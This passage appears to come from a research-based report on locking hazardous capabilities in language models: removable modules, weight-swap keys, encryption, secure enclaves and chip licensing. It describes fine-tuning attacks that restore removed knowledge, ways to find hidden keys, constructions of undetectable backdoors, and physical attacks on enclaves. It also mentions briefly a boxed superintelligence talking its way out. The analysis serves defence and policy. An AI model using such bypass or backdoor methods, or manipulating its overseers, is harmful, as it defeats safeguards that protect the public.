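Children's stories are a poor stand-in for dangerous knowledge, so Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison with models of 800 million weights. The general training text was 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, computer code and scientific papers. The four restricted subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which represented a company's private code. Each had about 40 million tokens. The general text included ordinary scientific papers so that a high score on virology would reflect knowledge of the subject rather than familiarity with the layout of a paper.

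GRAM again matched the filtered models closely on general text, unlocked subjects and locked subjects. With its virology module on, the model scored about 0.98 on virology. The researchers could also set the switch anywhere between 0 and 1. As they raised it, the virology score rose smoothly while general performance stayed flat. A key-holder could therefore, in principle, grant a weaker version of a capability, though nobody has shown what a half-on virology module would let a user do.

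The attack was the 512-sequence fine-tuning test, with up to 200 passes over the text. GRAM held up about as well as filtering, but the fine-tuning reversed most of what MaxEnt had removed. O'Brien and colleagues used roughly 300 times as much text to attack their filtered models, and nobody has reported how GRAM does against an attack of that size. Nobody has reported, either, whether a GRAM model with its module switched off can use restricted knowledge that a user supplies in the prompt. Filtered models can, and there is no obvious reason why a GRAM model couldn't.

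GRAM handled missing labels better than filtering or adapters did. The researchers hid the labels on half of the training text for models with 400 million weights. Filtering and adapters had to treat the unlabelled half as general text, and both scored 0.85 on the locked subjects, where lower is better. GRAM ran unlabelled text through the core and all the modules together and scored 0.60, with a small loss on general text (0.96 against 0.99), but the researchers had to shrink the modules and the core to get this result. They attribute the advantage to absorption but have not tested that explanation directly. If the advantage holds in larger models, it may be GRAM's most valuable property, since no developer has perfect labels for a subject like virology.

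A developer who relies on filtering needs five training runs to offer a general model and four others that each add one subject. GRAM needs only one run, which takes the same amount of computing as training an ordinary model, so it uses a fifth of the computing that filtering does. The modules also work in combination, so four modules give 16 possible sets of subjects. Filtering would need a separate run for each set.

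Roland and colleagues then trained models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, with virology as the unlocked subject. GRAM scored close to filtering at every size, so its scores on locked subjects also fell as the models grew. Scores after fine-tuning fell too, partly because the attack stayed at 512 sequences while the training data grew. Those sequences amount to 1.3% of a subject's training text at 800 million weights and about 0.2% at 5 billion. The results for the two largest sizes come from a single run each. At 5 billion, GRAM scored suspiciously well on virology because the researchers had changed a detail of the training procedure without adjusting another setting to match.

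The researchers acknowledge other unknowns besides the lack of tests at commercial scale. Nobody knows whether the later rounds of training, which teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, would strengthen or weaken the separation between core and modules. The scores measure how well a model predicts text, which usually goes along with practical ability but is not a test of it. GRAM also doesn't solve the problem of overlapping subjects, such as vaccine and weapons research.

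### Adapters and independently trained experts

A simpler design stores the restricted knowledge in adapters, whereas Locket's adapters hold refusals. In the version that Roland and colleagues tested, the developer trains the base model on general text alone, freezes it, and then trains one adapter on each restricted subject. A thief who has only the base model gets a filtered model, trained without the restricted subjects.

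At 800 million weights, adapters did about as well as GRAM, and they are easier to add to an existing training process. But switching on all four adapters at once lowered the virology score, while GRAM's score stayed the same. Adapters may also be too small to hold a large subject. Roland and colleagues say that their experiment favoured adapters because it used little restricted text and made only one pass over it. In a smaller comparison, they built GRAM's modules as adapters and found little difference, which suggests that the training procedure matters more than the shape of the removable part.

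DEMix goes further and gives each subject its own full-sized expert block, with no large core block that is always on. It did badly in the story test because each expert had to learn basic language again from a small share of the text. FlexOlmo, from the Allen Institute for AI, also uses separate experts but starts them all from a shared public model. Different organisations train experts on their own data, so they can contribute without handing that data over, and whoever runs the model can include or leave out any expert. When an owner withdraws an expert, the model loses a capability, much as it does with GRAM's switch, but that alone doesn't show how hard it would be to train the capability back in.

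### What the key-holder would hold

If the model stays on the developer's servers, the key is the right to turn a module on. A public authority would approve the vaccine laboratory, and the server would set the virology switch to 1 for that account. The authority can withdraw this permission at once. This setup improves on an ordinary permission because a student who finds a clever prompt is talking to a model whose virology module isn't running, so the prompt can bring out much less.

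Wybitul sketched a variation in which the model triggers the check. The developer would train it to activate its virology module only when the conversation turns to virology. Software outside the model would detect the activation, check whether the user is authorised and block the answer if not. An attacker who kept the module inactive to avoid detection would also lose access to the capabilities stored in it. He described this as entirely theoretical, and GRAM does not test it, because in GRAM the operator, rather than the model, turns modules on and off.

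O'Brien and colleagues mention an even simpler arrangement for served models. Everyone would use the same filtered model, but trusted users' sessions would also have access to a database of dual-use material, which the key-holder would control. The filtered model can use knowledge given in the prompt, so the authority could add or withdraw documents without retraining it. This arrangement would probably suit factual questions better than skills that take long practice, such as finding flaws in software.

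With an open-weight model, the developer would delete the restricted modules before publishing the rest, and the key would be the missing module. In the 800-million-weight model, a module has 49 million weights, or about 100 megabytes at two bytes per weight. Nobody could guess it like a password, and the public weights contain only what leaked into the core about the subject. Outsiders would have to retrain the model on the subject with their own data.

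However, this key contains the capability itself. If a laboratory is to run the module on its own computers, the authority has to give it a copy, which someone there could leak. The authority could instead keep the module on its own machines and answer the laboratory's requests from there, or encrypt the copy it hands over. A leaked module, like any leaked activation key for published weights, would keep working with every public copy of the old core.

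## Secret keys that rearrange released weights

The developer of a Tiered Language Model publishes all of its weights. A secret key lists which weights to move and where to put them in the network, and moving them gives the model additional skills. The key itself contains no knowledge, unlike a removable module.

A team from Mila, McGill University and ServiceNow Research proposed this design in June 2026 in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*. They want a lock that still works when everyone has the model's weights.

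### A key made of swaps

A weight's effect depends on its position in the network, so putting the same weights in a different order changes what the network computes. In *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks*, Guo, Wu and Weinberger (2020) used this to hide one image classifier inside another. They trained a single network on several tasks at once, with the weights in a different order for each task. With four tasks, accuracy on each stayed within one percentage point of the accuracy of a network trained on that task alone. They presented the method as a risk because an industrial spy could use it to smuggle a company's private model out inside a harmless one.

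Tiered Language Models apply the idea to authorised users and move larger pieces. Some swaps exchange two attention heads, groups of weights that let the model draw on earlier words as it processes the current one. Others exchange two neurons, each of which computes a single number from a layer's inputs and passes its effect on. The two units in a swap always come from different layers. The swapped units together hold about 5% of the model's weights.

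A developer can't add such a key to a finished model, because the model has to learn from the start to work in both arrangements. When the researchers randomly swapped 5% of the weights in Qwen3-8B, an existing open-weight model, its MMLU score fell from 74.7% to 50.8%.

### Training both arrangements

In the first stage, the model learns from ordinary public text in both arrangements. Call the weights that the key moves *M* and all the others *F*. *L*(public) is the prediction error on public text with the weights as published, and *L*(keyed) is the error on the same text after the swaps. The two groups of weights follow different gradients:

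gradient for *M* = ∇*L*(keyed)

gradient for *F* = ½ ∇*L*(public) + ½ ∇*L*(keyed)

Training updates the movable weights using only the errors of the keyed arrangement. Errors from the public arrangement don't affect them, so that arrangement can improve only by relying on the other 95% of the weights. This helps later, when the developer wants to change the movable weights without changing the public model.

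In the second stage, the developer trains the keyed arrangement on the restricted material and changes only *M*. Those weights are still part of the public model, so the training also has to penalise any change in what the public model does. It minimises

*L*(private) + β × KL(*p* ‖ *q*)

where *L*(private) is the keyed arrangement's error on the restricted material. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the public model's predictions on public text have drifted from their starting point:

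KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*t*) × ln(*p*(*t*) / *q*(*t*))

Here *p*(*t*) is the probability the public model gave to the next token *t* before this stage, *q*(*t*) is the probability it gives now, and the sum covers every possible token. Suppose the public model gave two words a 50% chance each before this stage. If it now gives them 60% and 40%, the divergence is about 0.02. If it gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.51, or 25 times as much, so the penalty falls far more heavily on large changes than on small ones. The researchers set β to 0.1. With lower values, the keyed model learned more of the restricted material, but the public model changed more.

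With this procedure, a developer would still have to filter virology out of the data for the first stage and teach it only in the second. Both arrangements learn from the public text, so any virology in that text ends up in the public model, where the key doesn't protect it.

### What the key unlocked

The researchers trained one model with 180 million weights on 18 billion tokens of English web text, and another with 650 million weights on 65 billion tokens. Models this small can't do anything dangerous, so the tests used three harmless substitutes for a restricted capability.

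In one experiment, the larger model trained on four billion tokens of Spanish in the keyed arrangement. In that arrangement, its prediction error on Spanish fell steadily while its error on English stayed stable. The public arrangement didn't improve at Spanish or get worse at English. Given the start of a sentence about the capital of Spain, the keyed arrangement continued in coherent Spanish, while the public arrangement repeated fragments of the prompt. An experiment with Portuguese gave very similar results.

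Another was instruction-following. After 500 training steps, a language model judge preferred the keyed model's answers in more than 85% of comparisons, up from about half at the start. The public model's rate fell to about 15%.

For the third, the researchers invented 400 people, each with an age, a profession, a hobby and a salary, and trained the smaller model on short biographies of them. Each biography's four sentences appeared in all 24 possible orders, so the model couldn't rely on the order. The keyed model learned every fact, and the public model never produced one.

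The design adds little computation to training. Running the keyed arrangement at every step would roughly double the computation, but running it once every 20 steps adds about 5% and works nearly as well. The public model also needs about 6% more steps than an ordinary model to reach the same prediction error. If these two increases multiply, training takes about 11% more computation. Applying the key after training takes a few milliseconds for a model with a billion weights.

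The researchers also built a 180-million-weight model with three keys, each moving a different 5% of the weights. They taught it German with the first key applied, then Turkish with the first two, then Spanish with all three. The model kept the earlier languages at each stage, and its English performance hardly changed. This arrangement suits clearance ranks, where each rank includes everything below it. It works poorly for a vaccine laboratory and a security firm, since neither should automatically get the other's skills. Roland and colleagues' modules, by contrast, work in any combination.

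In *Capability-Gated Language Models*, Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026) give each user a separate setting within one set of weights. They rewrite 84 of the model's weight tables so that each has ten levels, and lowering a level removes part of what that table can compute. A user under two restrictions gets the lower of the two levels at every table. In a model with 1.7 billion weights, they searched for settings that would lower its scores on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The chosen settings appeared to work on the questions used in the search, but on held-out questions the effect shrank by half or more, and for cybersecurity it reversed. Combining restrictions generally preserved or strengthened their effect, but it could damage the model's general ability even when each restriction alone did no harm.

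Vanagas and colleagues claim protection only against users who send requests to a server, and say that this kind of gating does not withstand changes to the weights. Tiered Language Models makes the more ambitious claim that its method protects released weights, so attacks on that method matter more.

### Attacks with the weights in hand

In the main attack, the attacker had the weights and half of the biographies but no key, and fine-tuned the whole public model on that half. If training on some hidden facts exposed the rest, the model would start to answer questions about the other half. It never did, even after 100 passes over the training text. Two comparison models that had never been trained on any of the biographies gave the same result.

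This is a meaningful success, because other methods fail the same kind of test. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, gave an attacker some of the facts a model was supposed to have unlearned. Fine-tuning on those facts recovered 88% of the original accuracy on other facts that nobody could have guessed from them. Deeb and Roger also warn that unlearning can look more robust than it is when the model learned the facts in a late round of fine-tuning. The tiered model learned the biographies that way, although it would learn all restricted material that way in this design.

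But the test provides little evidence about skills. The attacker had half of the invented biographies, which didn't help with the other half because one person's salary can't be inferred from another's. In contrast, a model that trains on some Spanish text gets better at Spanish it has never seen. The same is true of finding software flaws or planning a laboratory procedure, so an attacker could teach the model these skills from public examples.

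*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* reports in its appendices that an ordinary 180-million-weight model trained on two billion tokens of Spanish became about as good at Spanish as the keyed model trained on the same text. The researchers meant this to show that the design doesn't limit what the keyed model can learn, but it also shows that someone with enough Spanish text can get the skill without the key. Training the keyed model took about two and a half hours on eight high-end chips.

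Whether the hidden Spanish makes the public model quicker to learn the language remains unknown. The researchers could test this by fine-tuning two tiered models on growing amounts of Spanish text, one with Spanish already locked inside it and one without. If the first learned faster, the locked Spanish would be helping it despite the lock. If they learned equally fast, the lock would be about as good as leaving Spanish out of the training data. Neither the main experiments nor the appendices include such a test for any skill, which is the most important gap in the evidence for a government worried about virology.

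The researchers also tested partial keys by applying random portions of the correct swaps to the model with the hidden biographies, averaging over 100 draws for each portion. Accuracy stayed near zero until more than 90% of the swaps were in place, then rose steeply. Leaking a small part of the key would therefore reveal very little. The result is weaker evidence that the key would be hard to search for, because a searcher needs only a faint sign that a guess has helped. The test could miss such a sign because it counted correct answers, and a correct answer can become more likely long before the model gives it.

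The weights contain some information about the key. After private training, the neurons that the key moves tend to have smaller weights than the others. The researchers ranked units by the size of their weights and picked the smallest, taking exactly as many as the key moves. At best, just over half of their picks were right (an F1 score of 54%). The test favored the attacker by assuming knowledge of how many units to look for and how their weights were grouped. Even after identifying the units, an attacker would still have to work out which ones swap with each other.

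The trace was weaker in the three-key model, where the best overall score was 41%. The researchers attribute this to training several keys in sequence. That run also omitted a small penalty they had used elsewhere to limit changes to the movable weights, which may explain some of the difference.

They acknowledge that these attacks were limited, and that someone with a lot of computing power could try more adaptive ones.

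### How much the length of the key proves

The key has to record which units swap places. With *N* units to choose from and *k* swaps, the number of possible keys is

*N*! / ((*N* − 2*k*)! × 2ᵏ × *k*!)

For four units and one swap, the formula gives 24 / (2 × 2 × 1) = 6, which is the number of ways to pick a pair from four. The researchers apply it to heads and neurons separately. The base-2 logarithm of each result is the number of bits needed to record that part of the key, and adding the two gives the length of the whole key.

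For the 180-million-weight model, the shortest possible record of the key takes up an estimated 5.85 KiB, or about 48,000 bits. Ordinary encryption often uses keys of 128 or 256 bits, and nobody can try every key even at those lengths, so nobody could try all 2⁴⁸⁰⁰⁰ arrangements.

A large number of possible keys protects a lock only if an attacker has no faster method than trying them all. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has about 2⁸⁸ possible keys, yet people solve these ciphers by hand because some letters are more common than others. They can also tell when part of a solution is right, and build on it.

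Guo and colleagues also showed that a good arrangement of a network's weights can be easy to find among an enormous number of bad ones. By their count, the number of ways to order the weights of a single layer in their network has more than 150,000 digits. Yet they used a standard matching algorithm to rearrange a network trained to recognise 100 kinds of object so that it recognised a different set of ten. The rearranged network scored 90.6%, compared with 93.35% for a network trained on the ten directly. This isn't a way of breaking a lock, because the algorithm needed a network already trained on the ten kinds to copy, and anyone who has such a network already has the skill.

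Guo and colleagues also proved that deciding whether any rearrangement of a network performs a given task well enough is NP-complete, so nobody knows a fast method that works in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. A lock needs a stronger guarantee that its particular network is hard to search. The proof concerns only the hardest cases and relies on specially constructed examples, which may have little in common with a trained language model. Guo and colleagues also point out that the difficulty depends on how good a result the searcher demands.

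There can also be fewer possible keys than the length of the swap list suggests. Guo and colleagues generate the whole rearrangement from a seed of a few hundred bits, or even from a memorable password, so an attacker who knows the generating method has to search only the possible seeds. A random 256-bit seed would be safe from guessing, but a memorable password might not be.

*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* offers no cryptographic proof and cautions against reading the partial-key results as a guarantee. The short key takes up far less space than an adapter with the same effect (about 3 MiB for this model), but it is easy to leak, and a new key would require another pretraining run.

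### What cryptographers have proved about hidden triggers

Cryptographers have proved stronger results about backdoors, which are hidden rules that make a model behave differently when its input contains a particular trigger. Most researchers treat backdoors as attacks, but a password lock has the same structure, with the password as the trigger and the restricted skill as the changed behaviour.

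*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that a developer can't create a cryptographically secure trigger just by labelling training examples. If a model can learn to recognise the trigger from inputs marked as containing it or not, an outsider with as many marked examples can train a model to recognise it too. If the rule that defines the trigger is too hard to learn from examples, the developer's own training fails. Experiments on four models with seven to nine billion weights were consistent with this: both the developer and an outsider could train a model to learn a simple secret rule, but neither could do so for a rule based on a hard cryptographic problem.

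The theorem assumes that the outsider has seen working triggers, so it would apply to someone who obtained a log of authorised requests, but not necessarily to someone who has only the weights. Kaneko concludes that a key can stay hidden in the weights only if the developer puts it there by some means other than labels, and cites Draguns and colleagues (2024), who constructed weights directly. The theorem doesn't settle whether Tiered Language Models are secure, because their key enters through the arrangement of the weights during training.

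Digital signatures offer one way to build in a trigger. The holder of a secret signing key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce a new one. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how to add such a check to a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The check runs alongside the classifier and changes its answer whenever the input carries a valid signature. In the paper's example, a dishonest company trains a loan classifier for a bank and then sells customers small changes to their applications that guarantee approval.

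A public authority could use this to control access by signing each request it approves. The model would contain only the public key, so thieves would find no signing key in the file. If the signature scheme is secure, nobody without the signing key can find an input that sets off the trigger, even with all the weights, and collecting signed requests doesn't help anyone sign a new one. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that any network can be converted into one of similar size that gives the same answers and does not change under ordinary gradient-based training. This might protect against fine-tuning, but someone who holds the file can also edit the network directly.

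The guarantee covers the signature but not the skill. Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide the signature check from someone who reads the weights. That person can't forge a signature, but might be able to disable the check and use whatever it protects. If the bank could see the check but not forge a signature, its dishonest supplier would be caught but lose little else, whereas a capability lock fails completely if someone can bypass it.

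Goldwasser and colleagues have a second method that hides the backdoor even from people who can read all the weights. It works for certain simple networks with a single hidden layer, and the trainer tampers only with the random numbers used to set them up. The proof assumes that problems cryptographers already use to build encryption are hard to solve. However, anyone who sees a triggered input together with the original can activate the backdoor on any other input, and no one has shown that the method survives the further training that modern networks receive.

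Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, combine the advantages of both methods. Their backdoor stays hidden from someone with all the weights, and seeing triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. It works for any neural network if the developer first obfuscates it, rewriting it so that its outputs stay the same but its inner workings are extremely hard to understand. The proof requires indistinguishability obfuscation, a very strong form in which nobody can efficiently tell apart the rewritten versions of two programs that behave identically. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical and leave practical versions to future work.

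Even these results concern a different kind of secret. In the loan example, the person with the backdoor key chooses the answer, so the network doesn't need to contain any hidden knowledge. A locked virology model would need to contain a great deal of knowledge that remains inaccessible without the key, even to people who can inspect and alter every weight.

A suitable proof would show that nobody can efficiently distinguish a released model with a locked skill from one that never had it. It would also rule out extracting the skill, because anyone who could extract it could tell the two models apart. None of these papers gives such a proof for a skill in a trained language model. Tiered Language Models appear to fall short of that standard, because private training leaves a measurable trace in the weights that the key moves.

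## Encrypted weights and licensed chips

Encrypting a model's weights ordinarily protects them only until a machine decrypts them to run the model. To avoid exposing them, the machine can compute on the weights while they are still encrypted, or decrypt them only inside a part of the chip that the machine's owner can't read. A government could also control the chips that run the model instead of encrypting the weights. All of these methods lock a whole model or a whole machine, so they can lock a single capability, such as virology, only if the developer has already separated that capability from the rest of the model.

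### Running a model while it stays encrypted

Paul Christiano, who later became an AI safety researcher, suggested the first approach in 2010 for a different purpose. *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* imagines a superintelligent AI that nobody trusts but that might be able to design a trustworthy successor. The AI would run entirely under encryption, so it could think about the data people gave it but couldn't affect anything outside. A fixed program inside the box would test any successor the AI proposed. Only a successor that passed would replace the AI, and that successor could then send a single message out.

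Andrew Trask's 2017 tutorial, *Building Safe A.I.*, came closer to a capability lock. He trained a small neural network with encrypted weights, so its predictions were encrypted too. The person with the secret key could decrypt individual predictions or unlock the whole network. A reader on the forum LessWrong replied that this wouldn't contain a superintelligence, which could probably talk someone into letting it out. That objection matters less for a lock meant to keep people out, although a human buyer can also lie to a key-holder.

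Both ideas rely on homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without the key. If E(*a*) is the encrypted form of a number *a*, the scheme provides two operations, ⊕ and ⊗, such that

E(*a*) ⊕ E(*b*) decrypts to *a* + *b*

E(*a*) ⊗ E(*b*) decrypts to *a* × *b*

For example, a computer that receives E(3), E(5) and E(2) can work out E(3) ⊗ E(5) ⊕ E(2). The key-holder decrypts the result to 17, and the computer never learns any of the four numbers. Most of the work in a language model is additions and multiplications like these. The remaining steps need approximations built from the same two operations. The computer also has to refresh an encrypted number after a limited number of multiplications, and refreshing is slow.

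Running a language model under encryption is still far too slow for ordinary use. In *Cachemir*, Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026) needed just under 100 seconds on a graphics chip for each token written by Llama-3-8B, an older open-weight model with eight billion weights. At that rate, a 300-token answer would take about eight hours. Reading the question also takes time. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) processed a 128-token input in 366 seconds on one H100, a high-end Nvidia chip. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 94.5 seconds for an input of that length on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. *LLM-Redactor* (2026) estimates the overall slowdown at 10,000 to 100,000 times, without measuring it.

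These systems also encrypt the user's question and leave the weights readable on the server, whereas a capability lock needs to protect the weights. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) notes that a system can encrypt the weights instead, and that the choice affects speed. Encrypting the weights would probably be slower, because after the first layer the computer would be multiplying encrypted weights by encrypted intermediate results, which takes more work than multiplying an encrypted number by a readable one. The file would also be much larger. With the settings that Fan and colleagues used, a rough calculation gives up to 10 terabytes for eight billion encrypted weights, compared with 16 gigabytes for the ordinary file.

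Some systems save time by having the user's computer do the hardest steps on decrypted values. *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026) describes such a system for a model that reads genetic sequences. The system still took 1.86 hours per example. This approach also lets the user see the values between one shallow section of the network and the next, and work out the weights in each section by ordinary statistical fitting.

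Encrypted weights also create a problem for the key-holder. In the simplest version, the model's answers are encrypted under the same key as the weights, so if a public authority gave that key to a vaccine laboratory, the laboratory could decrypt the whole model. The authority would therefore have to decrypt every answer itself, and it could read them all. But unlike the other methods in this section, this one would reveal nothing about the weights even to someone who controlled the machine and copied everything in its memory.

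### Decrypting inside a secure enclave

A secure enclave is a part of a chip designed to keep code and data hidden from the machine's owner. The main processor encrypts the enclave's memory with keys that the rest of the computer never has. With recent Nvidia AI chips, this protection also covers the chip that does most of an AI model's calculations. An enclave can also produce an attestation, a signed statement about which software it is running, as Asad and Grunseid (2026) explain in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*.

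Suppose that a public agency holds the key to a model and a laboratory owns the machine. They could use an enclave like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and gives the agency the decryption key. The laboratory downloads the encrypted file, which needs no further protection.
2. The laboratory starts an enclave. As the software loads, the processor calculates a fingerprint of it, a short number that changes if anyone alters the program.
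3. The processor signs the fingerprint with a key that its manufacturer has certified. The AI chip signs a similar report about itself.
4. The agency checks both signatures and compares the fingerprint with those of programs it has approved. If they match, it sends the decryption key in a form that only this enclave can read.
5. The enclave decrypts the weights in protected memory and runs the model. The hardware encrypts whatever passes between the processor and the AI chip, or from one AI chip to another.

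The attestation shows which program is running but not whether it is safe. If the approved program has a bug that lets a user export the weights, the agency will still receive a valid attestation and send the key. The program also has to prevent fine-tuning, or at least keep any retrained weights inside the enclave. The agency would have to inspect the program and every later update.

Enclaves slow a model down very little when it answers requests. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) measured a 4–8% loss in throughput on the H100, which shrank as inputs and batches of requests grew. Asad and Grunseid tested Nvidia's newer B200 by running the same jobs on the same machine with the protection on and off. Well-configured systems lost about 1–3% when answering requests. Training on eight chips lost 10–13%, because the chips have to encrypt the large amounts of data they exchange.

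Standard software lost 30–40% of its speed in some set-ups, and Asad and Grunseid traced much of this to the way it sends instructions. The AI chip calculates as fast as before, but each instruction from the main processor takes about 12 microseconds longer because it goes through an encrypted channel. In a test program that sent about 181 instructions per step, the protection made each step 2.4 times slower. When the program sent the instructions together, the slowdown fell to 4%.

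Asad and Grunseid work for a company that sells confidential computing, but the earlier H100 results support the same conclusion. They did not measure how long attestation takes, but *EnclaveX* (2026), which tested a separate attestation system on Nvidia's H200, found that it did not slow the model's answers. An answer that would take eight hours under homomorphic encryption therefore takes barely longer than usual in a well-configured enclave.

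None of these speed tests measured how well the enclave keeps data secret. Academic teams showed in 2025 that someone with physical access to a server and fairly cheap equipment could defeat the protections of leading enclaves, including their attestations. Intel and AMD, which make the processors, replied that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind.

That reply is reasonable for the products' usual purpose, protecting a customer's data from the company that runs the computers. Those computers usually sit in a guarded data centre, where few people can tamper with them. A capability lock, however, has to keep the weights from the machine's owner, who can open the case at any time. An enclave is still useful against a remote thief or a careless employee. To stop a laboratory determined to extract the weights, the agency would also need to control the room where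 the machine stands.

### Chips that need a licence

A government could control the hardware without encrypting any model. Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues at the research institute RAND examined this in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), as an addition to export controls. Under one of their mechanisms, offline licensing, a chip works only with a current licence from an authority.

The licence can be a short message, signed by the authority, that names the chip and limits how long it may run or how much computing it may do. The chip checks the signature before it runs. It also needs a tamper-resistant counter to stop its owner from reusing an old licence. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down until it receives a new licence. The owner can load this from a memory stick, so the chip doesn't have to be online.

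RAND's other main mechanism would let a chip exchange data at full speed only with a fixed group of other chips. A buyer could then use a small group normally but couldn't combine many small purchases into a large training cluster.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), the first of the FlexHEG reports, proposes a more adaptable design. A second processor next to each AI chip would monitor how the chip is used and enforce rules, such as a limit on the size of a training run. A tamper-resistant enclosure would protect both. The authority could update the rules later, and the design would be open source so that buyers in other countries could check it for hidden functions. The enclosure is meant to address the weakness that physical attacks exposed in ordinary enclaves, but the design's security depends on hardware that still has to be built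 and tested.

A licence is a poor tool for locking one capability. If the authority lets a laboratory's licence lapse to stop its virology work, the laboratory also loses its translation software and everything else that runs on those chips. The chip only multiplies lists of numbers, and nothing in them shows whether the work is virology or translation. A rule that allowed only approved model files would be more precise, but it would still allow or block a whole file.

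Licensing also does nothing about chips without the mechanism. Many are already in use, and an open-weight model runs on any of them with enough memory. Retraining a model may not take many chips, since O'Brien and colleagues needed only two for the longest attack on their filtered biology models. Licences are better suited to controlling who trains very large models, which takes thousands of chips, than who uses a finished one.

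### The Chip Security Act and the dispute over kill switches

The main American bill on chip-level security, the Chip Security Act, is aimed at smuggling and would not create a licence of this kind. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster led a matching bill in the House. Its best-known idea is location verification, which Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains with a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. A server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which replies with cryptographic proof of its identity. No signal travels faster than light, so the time between question and answer sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

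distance ≤ speed of light × time ÷ 2

If a chip replies to the server within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Network delays make a chip seem farther away than it is, so a slow reply proves little, but no trick with the network can make it seem closer.

Accounts of what the Chip Security Act requires differ. According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, chipmakers would have to track the location of advanced chips and report suspected diversion. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과* (2026) describes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026 as much lighter. That version does not require companies to install location tracking or remote shutdown, accepts some existing security practices, and lets the Commerce Department waive parts of the rules. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act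 to curb semiconductor smuggling* adds that the department would have to study further safeguards. None of these accounts describes a licence in the bill, though such a study could conceivably lead to one.

The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March, according to its sponsor Huizenga in *UNANIMOUS*. Supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill. The Senate's version included it by November, but the Trump administration had not endorsed it, The Korea Times reported in *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December, Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) still listed location trackers among the measures under consideration. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure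 AI, told Marketplace there was up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass.

Nvidia has argued against giving anyone a way to disable its chips. Its chief security officer, David Reber, made the case in August 2025 in a post called *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He wrote that a built-in kill switch would be a single point of failure, which hackers and hostile governments would try to exploit, and that it would destroy trust in American technology. He distinguished kill switches from features like remote wiping on a phone, which the owner chooses to use.

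Supporters of location verification answer that locating a chip doesn't require the power to turn it off. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, told Transformer that one popular method uses an identity feature modern chips already have. FlexHEG is meant to address the broader fear of hidden functions with a design that anyone can inspect.

This is a good defence of location checks, but Reber's objection is stronger against licences. A thief who stole the authority's signing key could license chips that should be locked, though the theft alone wouldn't turn off anyone's chips. But if a hostile government, a computer failure or the authority itself stopped renewals for long enough, every chip that depends on them could shut down. Longer licences would give a hospital more time to find another solution, but they would let a smuggled chip run for longer.

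Nvidia has since accepted more tracking. On 30 November 2026 it said that some overseas cloud companies would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which checks what chips they have and where those chips are, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The software already covers more than 100,000 chips. But Korea JoongAng Daily reported in *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* that the software doesn't send data directly to Nvidia and can't identify smuggled chips by itself.

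### An illustration: a virology module locked to an approved machine

Combining enclaves with removable modules could in principle lock one capability. The following design is an illustration, and nobody has reported testing it as a whole.

A developer trains a model with GRAM, so that most of its virology knowledge sits in a removable module. The developer publishes the rest of the model for anyone to download, encrypts the virology module, and gives the key to a health agency. The agency could split the key among several officials so that none of them could release it alone. A vaccine laboratory applies for access and starts an approved program in an enclave. The agency checks the attestation and releases the key for one week, after which the program erases the key and the decrypted module.

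The whole model has to run inside the enclave, even though most of it is public. If only the small module ran there, the laboratory could see the numbers going into and out of it in every layer, and could probably use them to reconstruct its weights, just as a user could with the genomic model.

The design passes the first test, stopping use without the key, fairly well. An outsider would do better to ignore the encrypted module and teach the public model virology from published papers. How hard that is depends on GRAM, which matched data filtering, but only against a small attack. The attestation identifies a machine and a program but not a person's intentions, so a technician at the approved laboratory could still ask questions on behalf of someone else.

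The design should do well on the second test, which is leaving the rest of the model intact. A student who wants help with French grammar can use the public model on any computer without dealing with the agency. The laboratory loses a few per cent in speed if it configures the enclave well. Any other drawback comes from GRAM itself.

Withdrawing access, the third test, works only while the enclave is secure. If the agency refuses to renew the laboratory's weekly access, a secure enclave will erase the module, but the refusal has no effect on a copy someone has already extracted. The developer could encrypt each laboratory's copy with a different key so that a leaked key would open only one file, but every file would still contain the same module.

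The fourth test asks whether the lock survives release of the weights. It does until somebody gets a readable copy of the module, and every additional approved machine gives an attacker another chance. If each machine independently has a probability *p* of leaking the module in a year, the probability of at least one leak among *n* machines is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

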